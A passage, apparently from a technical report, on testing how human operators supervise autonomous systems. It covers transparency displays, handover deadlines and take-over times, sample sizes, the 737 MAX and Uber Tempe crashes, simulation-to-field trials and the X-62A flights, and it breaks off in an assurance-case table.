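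Whether this is a good trade depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If the advice is right 80% of the time, accepting 4 percentage points more of the right advice produces about 3 extra right decisions in every 100 missions. Acceptance of wrong advice would have to rise by 16 points to cancel that gain if both mistakes did equal harm, but by only 1.6 points if accepting wrong advice did ten times as much harm as rejecting right advice. The first experiment could not reliably have detected so small a rise, so a service guarding something valuable couldn't use that experiment to show that the fuller display was safe.

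These findings partly conflict with the 2022 review, in which some experiments found that transparency increased both correct acceptance and correct rejection. This may be because the software in those experiments failed in ways that were easier to recognise. The two sources also overlap, since at least one experiment in the review used the Recommender task. A service choosing a display should give more weight to the newer analysis on this point, because it examined rejection separately across several similar experiments. However, those experiments all come from one research programme and use one task.

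Professionals may also check less when a display shows them more. In an experiment in the review, airline pilots evaluated software's recommendations for where to divert an aircraft and verified them less often when the display was more transparent. Checking less saves time if the display shows enough to judge the recommendation, but it is dangerous if the recommendation depends on something the display leaves out.

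### Why people accept the wrong advice

A simple explanation is that checking takes effort. Tatasciore and colleagues tested a possible remedy by letting participants choose between the two displays for each mission. They expected people to read information more carefully if they had asked for it. The information appeared without a delay and added no significant clutter, but participants asked for it in only 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second. Across both experiments, 33 of the 161 participants never asked for it. Decisions were no more accurate with the choice than with either fixed display.

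In the first experiment, people rated each mission's difficulty before choosing a display, and they tended to ask for more information on the harder missions. The missions where they asked for more averaged 5.5 out of 10 for difficulty, compared with 3.9 for the others. This shows some awareness of when help would be useful, but it also makes the benefit of the extra information hard to measure. If people did worse on missions where they asked for more information, the reason might be that those missions were harder. Testers can solve this by sorting scenarios into easy and hard groups beforehand, then assigning displays at random within each group.

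Higher stakes had no clear effect on how often participants asked for the fuller display. They lost more of their bonus for mistakes on missions labelled high risk, but they asked for the display on 40% of those missions and 37% of the low-risk ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In an earlier experiment with the same kind of bonus, higher risk led people to check more and reject more wrong advice. The bonus was at most 30 Australian dollars, so neither result is strong evidence of how a guard would behave when a life was at risk.

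Effort may not be the whole explanation, because studying the information more closely doesn't always seem to improve decisions. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) varied the recommendation and the supporting information separately. The researchers expected the information to help most when people had no recommendation. The results suggested that people without a recommendation did scrutinise the information more, but that it improved their decisions only when a recommendation came with it. Recommendations made decisions faster and more accurate. Hiding the software's advice to make operators think for themselves may therefore worsen their decisions, even if they think more.

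People may also treat a reason as evidence whatever it contains. Tatasciore and colleagues couldn't separate this effect from that of useful information, because their fuller display always contained some. Testers could add a version with an empty reason, such as "Classified from sensor data". If operators accept as many wrong outputs with the empty reason as with a real one, and more than with no reason, the presence of a reason is enough to persuade them.

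A separate comparison should test whether operators catch fewer wrong alerts when checking takes longer. Testers could give every patrol operator the same alerts and reasons, but let some open the camera view instantly and make others wait ten seconds. If operators with the instant view reject many more wrong alerts, the service should spend its money on a faster camera link before it improves the wording of the reasons. Testers could also include both easy and hard scenes to see whether the delay matters mainly when the picture is difficult to interpret.

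### Which information helps, and who benefits

Showing the software's confidence as a number may help operators less than designers hope. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports an experiment with vehicle recommendations that were right 75% of the time. Transparency improved how accurately people used the advice, but confidence information did not. The test of confidence was probably less sensitive, because every participant used both a low-transparency and a high-transparency display, while different groups worked with and without confidence information. Still, the result is a reason to show the evidence behind a classification as well as a confidence percentage.

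The kind of error in the Recommender task suggests another change. When the software left out a condition, participants had to notice that a symbol was missing from the chart, and a missing symbol can be easy to overlook. A display could instead list the conditions on the map and mark the ones the software had not used. On the patrol, it might show "Flood report: not included in route". The software would need some way to detect that the report existed, and testers would have to check that the extra list didn't distract operators from the fence.

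Information that an operator needs in order to reject a dangerous error should appear without a click, since about a fifth of the students never requested the fuller display. If the thermal picture is the only way to spot that an "intruder" is a fox, it should appear beside the alert. Tatasciore and colleagues also cite research in which transparency did not offset the harm that time pressure or a second task did to decisions, so a fuller display is a poor substitute for reducing operators' workload.

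In unpublished data, Tatasciore and colleagues found that transparency gave more help to people who were better at keeping their attention on relevant information. A display that raises the average score could still leave a few operators worse off. Switching between displays at random may prevent people from learning how to use them. The first experiment did this with the basic and fuller displays, while the second gave each display its own block of missions and produced results closer to earlier research. But the second experiment also removed a six-second preview of each mission, so either change could explain the difference.

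In a recent study, *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 nautical navigators to interpret information from an autonomous collision-avoidance system. Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that in this setting transparency affected awareness and task performance but not workload. This result, from professionals, supports the earlier claim that transparency need not add to workload. However, the navigators interpreted the display without also having to run a ship, which would have been harder.

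In *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, Verhagen (2026) found in simulations that the effects of transparency and explanations changed with how much the person and the agent depended on each other. He also found initial evidence that people judge an agent's trustworthiness more accurately when they act jointly with it. A student who chooses between two plans never has to carry out either one, so the patrol's engineers should test displays on operators who must also redirect vehicles and deal with the consequences.

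In a further study of morally sensitive decisions, Verhagen found evidence that people took on more moral responsibility when the agent explained the possible consequences. This effect is useful if an operator has to approve a challenge to a stranger. But a person can feel more responsible without deciding better, so testers should also measure the quality of the decisions.

Language-model teammates need separate experiments. The researchers built the Recommender's display so that it reliably exposed errors, but people still did not reject significantly more bad advice. A language model's written reasons are less dependable, which would make the operator's job harder. Testers could collect a model's actual mistakes with the reasons it wrote for them, then show operators the same mistakes with no reason, with the model's reason, or with the relevant sensor picture. The testers should not write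 the reasons themselves, because an engineer who knows that an answer is wrong may include clues that the model would not.

### From students to operators in service

Twelve of the 17 experiments in the 2022 review used non-experts in the task. Students are reasonable participants for a first comparison of two displays, since testers can recruit enough of them to detect small effects. Experienced operators may know which information to ignore, recognise a bad recommendation without any explanation, or trust a familiar machine too readily. Testers can't tell from student results which of these will happen, so a service should use those results to narrow the choice of displays and then test the best two on its own operators.

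Sessions in the experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues lasted two and a half hours, including training and breaks. That is long enough to show a difference between displays, but perhaps too short for participants to learn when the software tends to fail, and far too short for them to form the habits that develop over several months on the job. Participants also learned after every mission whether the advice and their own decision had been right. A patrol operator who ignores an alert may never find out whether somebody was at the fence, so they have much less chance to learn from mistakes.

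The error rates are the hardest part to transfer. In the second experiment, a participant received wrong advice about once every five missions, or at least once every two and a half minutes on average. If patrol software were wrong once in 500 detections and an operator dealt with 50 a night, the operator would see an error about once in ten nights. By then, the operator might see no point in checking, so a display could look safer in an experiment with frequent errors than it would be in service.

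Testers can vary the error rate to see how much it affects operators. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes an experiment that gave different groups different levels of reliability and transparency. Separate groups help because someone who has used unreliable software may remain suspicious after it improves. But even the reliable group has to see some errors, or the experiment can't show whether its members reject wrong advice.

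For very reliable software, testers can show each operator a long run of correct outputs followed by one wrong one. Each operator can meet a first error only once, so this test needs many people. Testers need about 40 operators for each display to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 30% in the share who accept the error, at the usual 5% significance level. A service with only 20 operators could use the test only to detect much larger differences, and would have to rely more on safeguards that work even when the operator accepts the wrong advice.

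## Testing handovers and rare failures

The more reliable a system is, the less practice its operator gets at catching its failures. A patrol operator whose vehicles have gone three months without a fault has little reason to keep checking them, and may not have steered one by hand since training. If a vehicle then loses its position and heads for the road, the operator has to notice, work out what has happened while the vehicle is still moving, and steer it by hand, a skill that has faded.

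### Why a rare failure is hard to catch

People are poor at watching for long periods, and watching a reliable machine is rarely useful. If a vehicle fails once in 200 shifts, an operator who looks away for five minutes will nearly always miss nothing. Each shift without a failure then makes looking away seem safer.

Operators' skills fade because the machine does the work. In a talk reported in the Volpe Center's *Rethinking the Human-Autonomy Architecture* (2017), Amy Pritchett said that airline pilots fly by hand for only two to seven minutes of an average flight. Pilots with a lot of hand-flying experience can draw on it when supervising an autopilot, but more powerful systems give them less chance to gain that experience. Someone who has been steering also knows the vehicle's speed, its heading and what is nearby, whereas a supervisor may have to gather all this from a screen after an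 alarm sounds.

Giving the operator part of the job may help. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), pilots did a targeting task with different amounts of automation. They responded faster to a monitoring task when the computer found and identified the target but left them to release the weapon than when the targeting task was fully automated. For ordinary driving, however, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports mixed findings on both workload and how much drivers look away from the road. Some studies found that drivers looked away much more with partial automation.

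In 2014, Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared lower and higher degrees of automation. The degree is higher if software does more of a step or takes on later steps. The steps, in order, are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The researchers calculated Kendall's tau for each experiment, which is 1 if results always improve as automation increases and −1 if they always get worse. The average was 0.51 for routine performance and −0.34 for performance after the automation broke down and people had to do the task by hand. Workload and situation awareness tended to fall as automation increased.

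The harm seemed greatest where software went from analysing information to choosing the action. Among six experiments that included this change, tau averaged 0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown. The second figure appears to come from only two experiments, which weakens it as evidence for leaving the choice to the operator. Tau also measures how consistently results change rather than how much, so −0.90 could describe a small but consistent loss.

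Jamieson and Skraaning, who ran the nuclear control-room experiments on transparency, doubt that anyone can use such data to predict performance in a reasonably complex system. They think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and are essentially unpredictable. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, replied to a different critic that simplifying or extending the model could answer some of the doubts about its use in design. He co-wrote the meta-analysis, so he was defending his own work. The doubts are reasonable, since most of the 18 experiments used students. The meta-analysis gives testers a good reason to include breakdowns in every trial, but they can't use it to predict how often a patrol operator will miss one.

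### The stages of a handover

A handover can fail at several points, and each needs a different fix. Suppose a patrol vehicle loses its position and heads for a road 60 metres away. As in the car-park detour, it would arrive in 30 seconds. Sending a stop command takes 5 seconds, and the vehicle then takes up to 5 more to halt. The deadlines in the table run from the start of the fault.

| Stage | Pass criterion | Deadline |
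|---|---|---|
| Alert | The vehicle detects the fault and sounds an alert that identifies the vehicle | 1 second |
| Noticing | The operator looks at that vehicle's display | 5 seconds |
| Understanding | The operator knows that the vehicle has lost its position and is heading for the road | 11 seconds |
| Deciding | The operator chooses a response that will keep the vehicle off the road | 15 seconds |
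| Acting | The operator sends the right command to the right vehicle | 20 seconds |
| Stabilising | The vehicle has halted at least 10 metres from the road and stays there until the operator has a safe plan for moving it | 25 seconds |

Only the last deadline should decide whether the operator passes. Someone who notices the problem at once has more time to decide, and shouldn't fail for using it. The other deadlines help testers find out what went wrong. If operators look at the display within 3 seconds but take 20 to understand it, a louder alarm won't help.

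Understanding is the hardest stage to time, because asking operators questions during an emergency would interfere with their response. Testers can replay the recording immediately afterwards and ask what the operator believed at each point, although operators may believe they already knew things they only learned later. Some operators will press "stop" by reflex without knowing what is wrong. They pass the first 25 seconds of the test easily, then restart the vehicle and send it towards the road again. The trial therefore has to continue after the vehicle halts.

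A handover can be unreliable even when each stage has a high pass rate. If each of the six stages succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole handover succeeds only 94% of the time.

Tests should also cover handing control back to the vehicle. Testers should have some operators try this before the vehicle has recovered its position, and check that the vehicle rejects the handover and that the operator notices. Otherwise, each may leave the steering to the other, which is a particularly dangerous form of mode confusion.

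### How long people take

Most of the data on handover times comes from cars. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. It defined take-over time as the time from an alert or a critical event on the road until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The studies reported 520 average times for different groups and conditions. These ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds.

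Drivers holding a device such as a phone took an average of 1.33 seconds longer to take over. Alerts with sound or vibration produced responses about 1.4 seconds faster than purely visual ones, although few studies made that comparison. Drivers with a large time budget took an average of 1.35 seconds longer, and may have used the extra time to check the mirrors or adjust their position. Testers therefore can't assume that a time measured with a 5-second warning will hold with a 30-second one, and a slow average isn't necessarily bad.

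An average is the wrong figure for setting the length of a warning, because the accidents come from the slowest people. Response times usually have a long tail of slow responses, and a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow a normal curve, is a convenient way to represent it. Suppose the median is 2.5 seconds and the standard deviation of the logarithms is 0.5. The time by which a given share of people have responded is

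time = 2.5 × e^(0.5z)

where z is the matching point on the normal curve. For 99% of people, z = 2.326.

| Share who have responded | Time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 seconds |
| 95% | 5.7 seconds |
| 99% | 8.0 seconds |
| 99.9% | 11.7 seconds |

The mean in this example is 2.8 seconds, close to Zhang's average. If a designer allowed 2.8 seconds, about 40% of drivers would take over too late, and even with 5 seconds about 8% would. These percentages are only as reliable as the assumed spread, and a test on 20 people provides almost no information about the slowest 1%.

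The published averages are probably also too low because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, they leave out people who never reacted. If 2% of operators don't respond at all, even a longer warning can't raise the success rate above 98%, so an acceptance test must count them as failures instead of dropping them. Nearly all the studies also used simulators, where participants weren't at risk of injury.

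Take-over time doesn't measure what the driver does after taking over. In some studies, drivers responded quickly but dangerously, braking or steering violently. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to set a safe warning time, and suggest that engineers work on longer-range sensors rather than new kinds of alert. A remote patrol operator with three vehicles will have different take-over times from a driver, so the service has to collect its own data.

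### How many first-time operators a test needs

To show a 90% success rate with 95% confidence, a test needs 29 operators and no failures. Showing a 95% success rate takes 59 operators (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048), and showing 99% takes 299 (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495). If the plan allows one failure, the numbers rise to 93 for a 95% success rate and 473 for 99%.

Even if operators succeed 99% of the time, the chance that all 59 succeed is only 55%. The results also apply only to the failure that the testers used. If they divide 60 operators equally among five kinds of failure and everyone succeeds, the trial supports about 95% success across that mixture, but only 78% for any one kind, which has 12 operators.

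Only the first failure surprises an operator, so giving ten operators 30 failures each does not produce 300 results for surprise failures. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over about 1 second faster the second time. Of the 129 studies they reviewed, 92 tested the same people under more than one condition, so the published times may partly reflect practice.

In the lognormal example with a 5-second limit, about 8% of people respond too late on their first exposure. If the average response time then falls by 1 second and the relative spread stays the same, only about 1.2% respond too late on later exposures. Ten operators facing 30 failures each would produce 10 first exposures and 290 practised ones, and about 1.4% of all the responses would be late. A tester who reported only this combined figure would understate the 8% late rate on first exposures, which is the rate that matters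 for rare failures.

Testers can still use repeated trials to measure how quickly operators improve and how long the improvement lasts. If the service drills every operator on lost-position faults twice a year, testers can also use operators who have had the same drills, provided that the fault comes without warning and months after the last drill. The fault should follow an ordinary, uneventful stretch of work, and testers need to stop participants from telling their colleagues about it.

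Few services can spare 299 operators for a trial, and showing 99.9% success would take 2,995. If a missed failure could kill someone, the authority will often need more confidence than any trial with people can provide.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 346 people, show what can happen when a safety assessment assumes how operators will respond. This account follows the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), which the board based on preliminary information while the investigations continued.

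The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to bring the nose down. MCAS activated when either of two sensors gave too high a reading for the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, so one faulty sensor could set it off. Pilots could stop the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the high reading persisted, MCAS moved the stabiliser again 5 seconds later.

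Boeing considered what would happen if MCAS acted when it shouldn't. It classified that hazard as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would recognise the movement, counteract it at once and follow the procedure for a runaway stabiliser. The classification determined how strict the design's safety requirements would be. Boeing used the same assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with Federal Aviation Administration guidance.

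Boeing had also tested pilots in a simulator, but its engineers produced the fault by moving the stabiliser directly, without simulating the failed sensor that might cause it. A bad angle-of-attack reading also sets off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. The pilots in the simulator had only the stabiliser movement to diagnose, without these distractions.

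Three crews later met the real fault, and each responded differently. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, the crew switched off the electric trim that MCAS used. The captain briefly switched it back on, but the problem returned almost immediately, so the trim was switched off again. The crew also worked through three checklists, and landed safely. On the same aircraft's next flight, another crew countered the nose-down movement more than 20 times in six minutes, but didn't fully counter the last few, and the aircraft crashed into the sea.

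After that crash, the FAA told pilots in an emergency directive to switch off the trim and leave it off. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew discussed the trim switches and apparently used them, but the aircraft was still out of trim and they had to keep pulling to hold it level. The flight data suggest that the trim was on again about half a minute before impact, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more. In terms of the handover stages, this crew noticed the fault and acted on it but never stabilised the aircraft.

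NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said the crews had not reacted as Boeing and the regulator assumed they would, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. The board recommended that manufacturers consider every alert a failure could set off, and that the FAA develop proper methods for checking assumptions about pilots. HeraldNet reported a suggestion that tests include regular airline pilots as well as highly experienced test pilots.

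A better simulator test would have fed in a false sensor reading and let all the consequences follow. The same applies to the patrol. If testers make a vehicle swerve by remote control, the operator sees it swerve while the display shows no fault. Freezing the vehicle's position reading is closer to a real failure, because the operator may see a stationary symbol on the map, a moving camera picture and two alerts that seem to contradict each other.

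### The test car in Tempe

Uber also relied on a person to respond in an emergency in its self-driving test cars. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) found that the operator in the fatal crash had been streaming a television show on her phone. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was on its second lap of a set route.

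The board gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. But it also called prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency and criticised Uber for failing to plan for it. Uber had recently cut the crew from two operators to one. Cameras in the cars filmed the operators, but managers rarely checked the recordings. The company also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking during tests, without fully replacing what they did.

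Company procedure told operators to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. That shortens the acting stage but doesn't help someone who hasn't noticed the danger. Operators were also supposed to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not because the software had misclassified something. An operator who saw a pedestrian ahead might wait to see whether the car would brake, and waiting would use up the time needed to stop.

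The software gave no alert when it began its one-second braking delay, 1.2 seconds before impact. An alert then would have come too late for the operator to stop the car. Police estimated that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, so at 43 mph she would have had to start full braking about 1.1 seconds before reaching the pedestrian. That would have left her about a tenth of a second to hear the alert, look up and press the pedal. The board still concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, because she could have seen the pedestrian for herself.

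The arrangement therefore depended on operators' sustained attention, which the company could already check. Reviewers could have used the existing video to measure how often operators looked away, and whether they did so more on the second lap than on the first. Staging a hazard on a closed track after an hour of uneventful driving would have tested whether operators noticed it and responded in time.

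After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in the car and began monitoring operators' attention in real time. It also made Volvo's safety systems available during automated driving and let its own software brake as hard as its limits allowed, even when braking couldn't prevent a collision. The last change makes the car less dependent on the operator, although by a rough calculation it would only have cut the speed at impact from 39 mph to about 35.

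### Reaching a safe state without the operator

Engineers can make a vehicle stop by itself when it can no longer determine its position, instead of asking the operator to rescue it in 30 seconds. The operator then has the much easier task of deciding what to do with a stationary vehicle. Pritchett has argued that engineers too readily accept the person's role as supervisor and then quibble over the interface, the training and the procedures. She is surely right that the role itself should be open to question when failures unfold faster than people can respond.

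An automatic fallback is also easier to test. Testing a run-time monitor avoids the problem of human operators getting bored or learning to expect the fault. Engineers can run 2,995 simulated failures overnight, more than any service could test with first-time operators. They have to vary the conditions, because 2,995 identical runs may amount to a single test. If the simulation leaves out ice, none of the runs will show how the fallback handles it.

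The fallback works only if something detects the failure. For most of the available time, Uber's software predicted that the pedestrian would stay out of the car's path, so a rule that braked whenever the software predicted a collision would not have triggered until the last moment. A monitor should therefore have its own source of information, such as a separate sensor that stops the patrol vehicle if anything solid is within 3 metres.

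The 737 MAX shows the danger of automatic correction based on too little information. MCAS acted on the reading of a single sensor without waiting for the pilots, and the same bad reading produced alerts that made the crew's job harder. Because one broken sensor can cause both the fallback and the operator to fail, multiplying their separate failure rates can underestimate the risk. If the fallback fails once in 1,000 faults and the operator misses 8%, both will fail in 8 of 100,000 faults only if the two failures are independent.

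Stopping has its own dangers. A patrol vehicle that stops in the road may cause the accident it was trying to avoid, and an aircraft can't stop at all. False alarms matter too, as Uber's engineers recognised when they delayed the brakes. Suppose a patrol vehicle loses its position once in 200 nights, but a cautious monitor also stops it needlessly for two minutes every night. Over that time, the fence goes unwatched for 400 minutes to prevent one runaway vehicle. Many services would accept that, unless intruders learned how to trigger the stop.

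Engineers can also combine the two approaches by having the vehicle slow down as soon as it alerts the operator. Halving the patrol vehicle's speed gives the operator 60 seconds instead of 30, and if nobody responds, the vehicle stops. Uber's car already did something like this for routine handovers, so the operator got the most help when there was the most time. When the car was about to leave its mapped area, it warned the operator early, and if nobody took over, it sounded a second alert and slowed down.

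### Help from a distance

A driverless vehicle that has stopped safely may still need a person to get it moving. In remote assistance, someone elsewhere answers a query from the vehicle or approves a new route, and the vehicle does the driving. The assistant is under less time pressure than a driver in an emergency takeover, but starts with no knowledge of the scene and has to work out what is happening from the cameras.

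How long a stopped vehicle waits depends on how many vehicles each assistant supports and whether assistants share the work. Suppose one assistant supports 20 vehicles, each vehicle requests help once every two hours on average, and each request takes 3 minutes. The assistant is busy half the time, so if requests arrive at random, about half of them have to wait. Three assistants sharing 60 vehicles are just as busy, but a standard queueing formula gives only about a 24% chance of waiting, because at least one of the three is often free.

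That calculation fails when one event stops many vehicles together. If a flood or a power cut makes all 60 request help at once, three assistants need an hour to clear the queue. A test with requests at their usual rate would not reveal this delay, so testers should also simulate a mass stoppage. They should include some requests where the vehicle proposes a dangerous route, since an assistant with 20 vehicles waiting has a strong incentive to approve any proposed route.

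The authority also has to decide how long the system can safely stay stopped. A patrol vehicle can sit in a field all night, but if it blocks the only gate an ambulance can use, even a few minutes may be too long.

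## Moving to realistic trials and deciding whether to accept the system

A service could run the patrol for a month before buying the system and still not see the most important failure. If each vehicle loses its position once in 200 nights, there is about a 64% chance that none of three vehicles will do so during a 30-night trial. The authority therefore has to combine a short realistic trial with simulations, where engineers can produce as many faults as they like but have to leave out much of the real world.

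### From simulation to the field

Testers usually start with a simulation and replace its parts with real ones a few at a time. The Department of Defense calls this live, virtual and constructive testing. A live trial uses real people and equipment in real surroundings. In a virtual trial, real people operate simulated equipment, and a constructive trial simulates the people as well. For the patrol, the sequence might look like this:

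| Trial | What is real | What it adds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive | The vehicles' software | Thousands of nights with different faults and weather | How real operators behave |
| Virtual | The software and the operators | Operators' reactions, mistakes and workload | Whether real vehicles and sensors behave like the simulated ones |
| Mixed | The software, operators and vehicles, with simulated intruders | Radio delays, braking and rough ground | Whether the cameras detect real people |
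| Field | Everything, with planted intruders | Fog, foxes, tired operators and interruptions from colleagues | Failures too rare to occur during the trial |

Virtual trials are a good way to involve operators early. Sparrow and colleagues point out that engineers have no theory to guide the design of interfaces between people and autonomous systems, so during development they need to run experiments with actual operators or people very like them. Operators in a virtual trial can let a vehicle drive into traffic without hurting anyone, and engineers can still change the display afterwards.

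The department recommends running the vehicle's actual software in the simulation where practical, because a simplified copy may not have the same faults. It also warns that some decision software works properly only in real time. If each simulated failure lasts two minutes, running 2,995 of them in real time takes about 100 hours on one computer, so engineers would need ten computers to finish overnight. Trials that include an operator also have to run in real time.

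Testers can also try the software on a cheaper vehicle first. For aircraft, the department suggests moving from a simulated physics model to a small drone, then to a research jet, finally to the aircraft the service will use. The patrol's engineers could start with a light electric cart, which would do less damage if it hit something. Results about choosing a route might carry over to the real vehicle, but stopping distances wouldn't, because the cart is lighter.

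### What has to match before results carry over

Department policy requires testers to validate every simulation that supports a decision and to accredit it for a specific use, because an accurate model of a vehicle's brakes, for example, is not evidence that operators react in the simulator as they would at work. The department also prefers simulations that the government owns, since a developer may have tuned the software to its own simulations.

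Testers validate a simulation by comparing its results, including their spread, with those from live trials. Suppose operators have 20 seconds to send a stop command and take 12 seconds on average, both in the simulator and in the field. The standard deviation is 2 seconds in the simulator and 5 in the field. If the times are normally distributed, about 0.003% of commands would be late in the simulator and 5.5% in the field. A tester who compared only the averages would conclude that the simulator was accurate.

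The field figure is itself uncertain. If it comes from 20 runs, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 3.8 to 7.3 seconds, so between about 2% and 14% of commands would be late. Testers can learn more from a few field runs if they write down the simulation's prediction for each one beforehand. Otherwise, they may adjust the simulation until it fits those runs and then count the fit as evidence that it is accurate.

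Sparrow and colleagues argue that testers can't draw a representative sample of field conditions, because nobody knows how often an autonomous system will meet each combination of them. They propose searching for conditions that cause trouble instead. For the patrol, testers could use the simulation to find the conditions where operators barely stop the vehicle in time, and do most of the field runs in those conditions. The results would exaggerate how often the patrol fails on an ordinary night, so testers would also need some runs on ordinary nights.

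The department also wants final trials to combine threats and to include the other people and equipment the system will work with. A patrol might cope with fog or a jammed radio link alone but not with both at once, because the operator depends more on the vehicle's reports when the fixed cameras show only fog.

### Testing with the operator in, on or out of the loop

Because the operator's role can change during a mission, the department says testers have to evaluate a system with and without human involvement, including cases where the system relies on someone to intervene and nobody does.

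When the operator is in the loop, the vehicle should do nothing until the operator answers. Testers can withhold the answer and see what the vehicle does. If it waits indefinitely in front of a possible intruder, the fence beyond it goes unwatched. The operator is not in the loop if the vehicle eventually proceeds without an answer.

When the operator is on the loop, the vehicle acts unless someone stops it, so testers need to make it attempt some bad actions and measure how many the operator stops in time. They should repeat some of these runs with nobody at the controls to find out how much damage the vehicle would do.

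With nobody in or on the loop, the trial depends on the machine's own limits and its ability to reach a safe state. People still matter because, as Porter, McAnally and colleagues point out in *Trustworthy Autonomy* (2020), even a fully autonomous system gets its initial orders from someone. Testers can plant an easy mistake, such as an outdated map, in a mission that operators have to set up, and see whether anyone notices before the vehicle leaves.

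The changes between these arrangements need their own tests. A vehicle might patrol a valley without radio contact and then, as soon as contact returns, need a decision from an operator who has seen nothing for ten minutes.

An operator may also have formal control of a system without affecting what it does. The Department of Defense gives the example of missile defence, where people may have too little time to respond, or may trust the system blindly or not at all. Testers can check for this in a simulator by running the same attacks with the operator's controls connected and then secretly disconnected. If the results are no worse with the controls disconnected, the operator was contributing nothing in those scenarios, and the authority shouldn't count human judgment as a safeguard.

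### The X-62A trials

DARPA, the US military's research agency, and the Air Force Test Pilot School followed a similar progression with the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that software can fly. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the software learned to dogfight through billions of simulations and consistently beat human pilots in simulation. But the simulations had no rule against overloading the airframe, so some wins may have needed manoeuvres that would break a real aircraft. The developers added structural limits before live trials.

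In late 2022, the software began flying the real aircraft against simulated opponents, with simulated weapons and a safety pilot on board. DARPA (2023) reported no major problems but some differences from the simulations. Air Force Research Laboratory staff called live flights critical for checking how far the simulator differed from reality.

The first dogfights with a crewed F-16 followed in September 2023. According to DefenseScoop (2024), the X-62A first flew defensively, then offensively, and finally nose to nose, when the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. This order let the team gain experience before the most dangerous encounters.

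FlightGlobal reports that the two safety pilots never had to intervene in the dogfights. This is encouraging evidence about the software, but it doesn't show how quickly the pilots would have noticed a dangerous manoeuvre and taken over. If 1,200 miles per hour was the closing speed, the aircraft would have covered a 2,000-foot gap in 1.1 seconds. A pilot who waited until they were that close would have had almost no time to act, so safety must have depended on earlier decisions and on limits agreed before the flight.

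The number of flights is also small. Edwards Air Force Base gives a total of 21 test flights, whereas Air & Space Forces Magazine reports 21 before the dogfights began. Even if the software had stayed the same, 21 flights without an intervention would be consistent with needing one in up to 13% of flights. But the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during testing, so the flights weren't 21 tests of the final version. DARPA also classified the results of the dogfights, so outsiders can't compare the software with a human baseline.

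*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes a September 2024 test on the same aircraft with the roles reversed. A human pilot gave the commands, and software blended them with those of a backup controller to keep the aircraft within safe limits. The software passed all 14 test points, including some where the pilot deliberately pushed against the limits. Those points are more informative than the same number of ordinary flights because the limiter has to work every time. If the 14 tests had been similar and independent, passing them all would show with 95% confidence only that the success rate was at least about 81%. These tests were less alike than that, since they covered different combinations of limits.

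The X-62A trials left out much of what combat software will face. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists real sensors, contested environments and uncooperative opponents among the things missing. The Test Pilot School has since started to add real sensors. In April 2026, the software used a live infrared sensor to intercept another aircraft, as EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts of a T-38 jet in eight flights. Intercepting a real aircraft is an advance on simulated targets, but the figure comes from the company that supplied the sensor and the software, and it means little without the number of attempts.

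A safety pilot is also a poor substitute for the eventual operator, because the safety pilot sits in the aircraft, feels it move and has no other aircraft to supervise. *Air force advances human-machine teaming with autonomous collaborative platforms* (Hodges, 2025) describes a training event in which the pilots of an F-16C and an F-15E each controlled two XQ-58A drones while flying their own aircraft. A pilot in that position may notice a drone's mistake much later than a safety pilot would.

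DARPA's programme did study pilots with divided attention. I-Connect007's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* reports that test pilots flew L-29 jet trainers to help measure how far pilots trust software to handle a dogfight while they manage the wider battle. An operator would have a similar job, but trust is a poor guide to whether a pilot would catch a mistake. The Air Force now has more aircraft for such trials. Stassis (2026), in *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s*, reports that flights have begun with other F-16s that software can fly.

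### An assurance case for one claim

An assurance case helps the authority see how results from different trials support a decision. In one common form, the engineers break a claim into smaller ones and give the argument and evidence for each. "Trained operators will stop an unsafe action in time" is too vague to support, so the patrol's engineers might write: "When a vehicle loses track of its position and heads for the road, a trained operator supervising three vehicles will stop it at least 10 metres from the road."

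The results in this example are invented. The last column gives the highest failure rate that is consistent with each result at 95% confidence.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Highest failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| The engineers know the ways this can happen | System-Theoretic Process Analysis and a computer search of the vehicle's modes | No figure |
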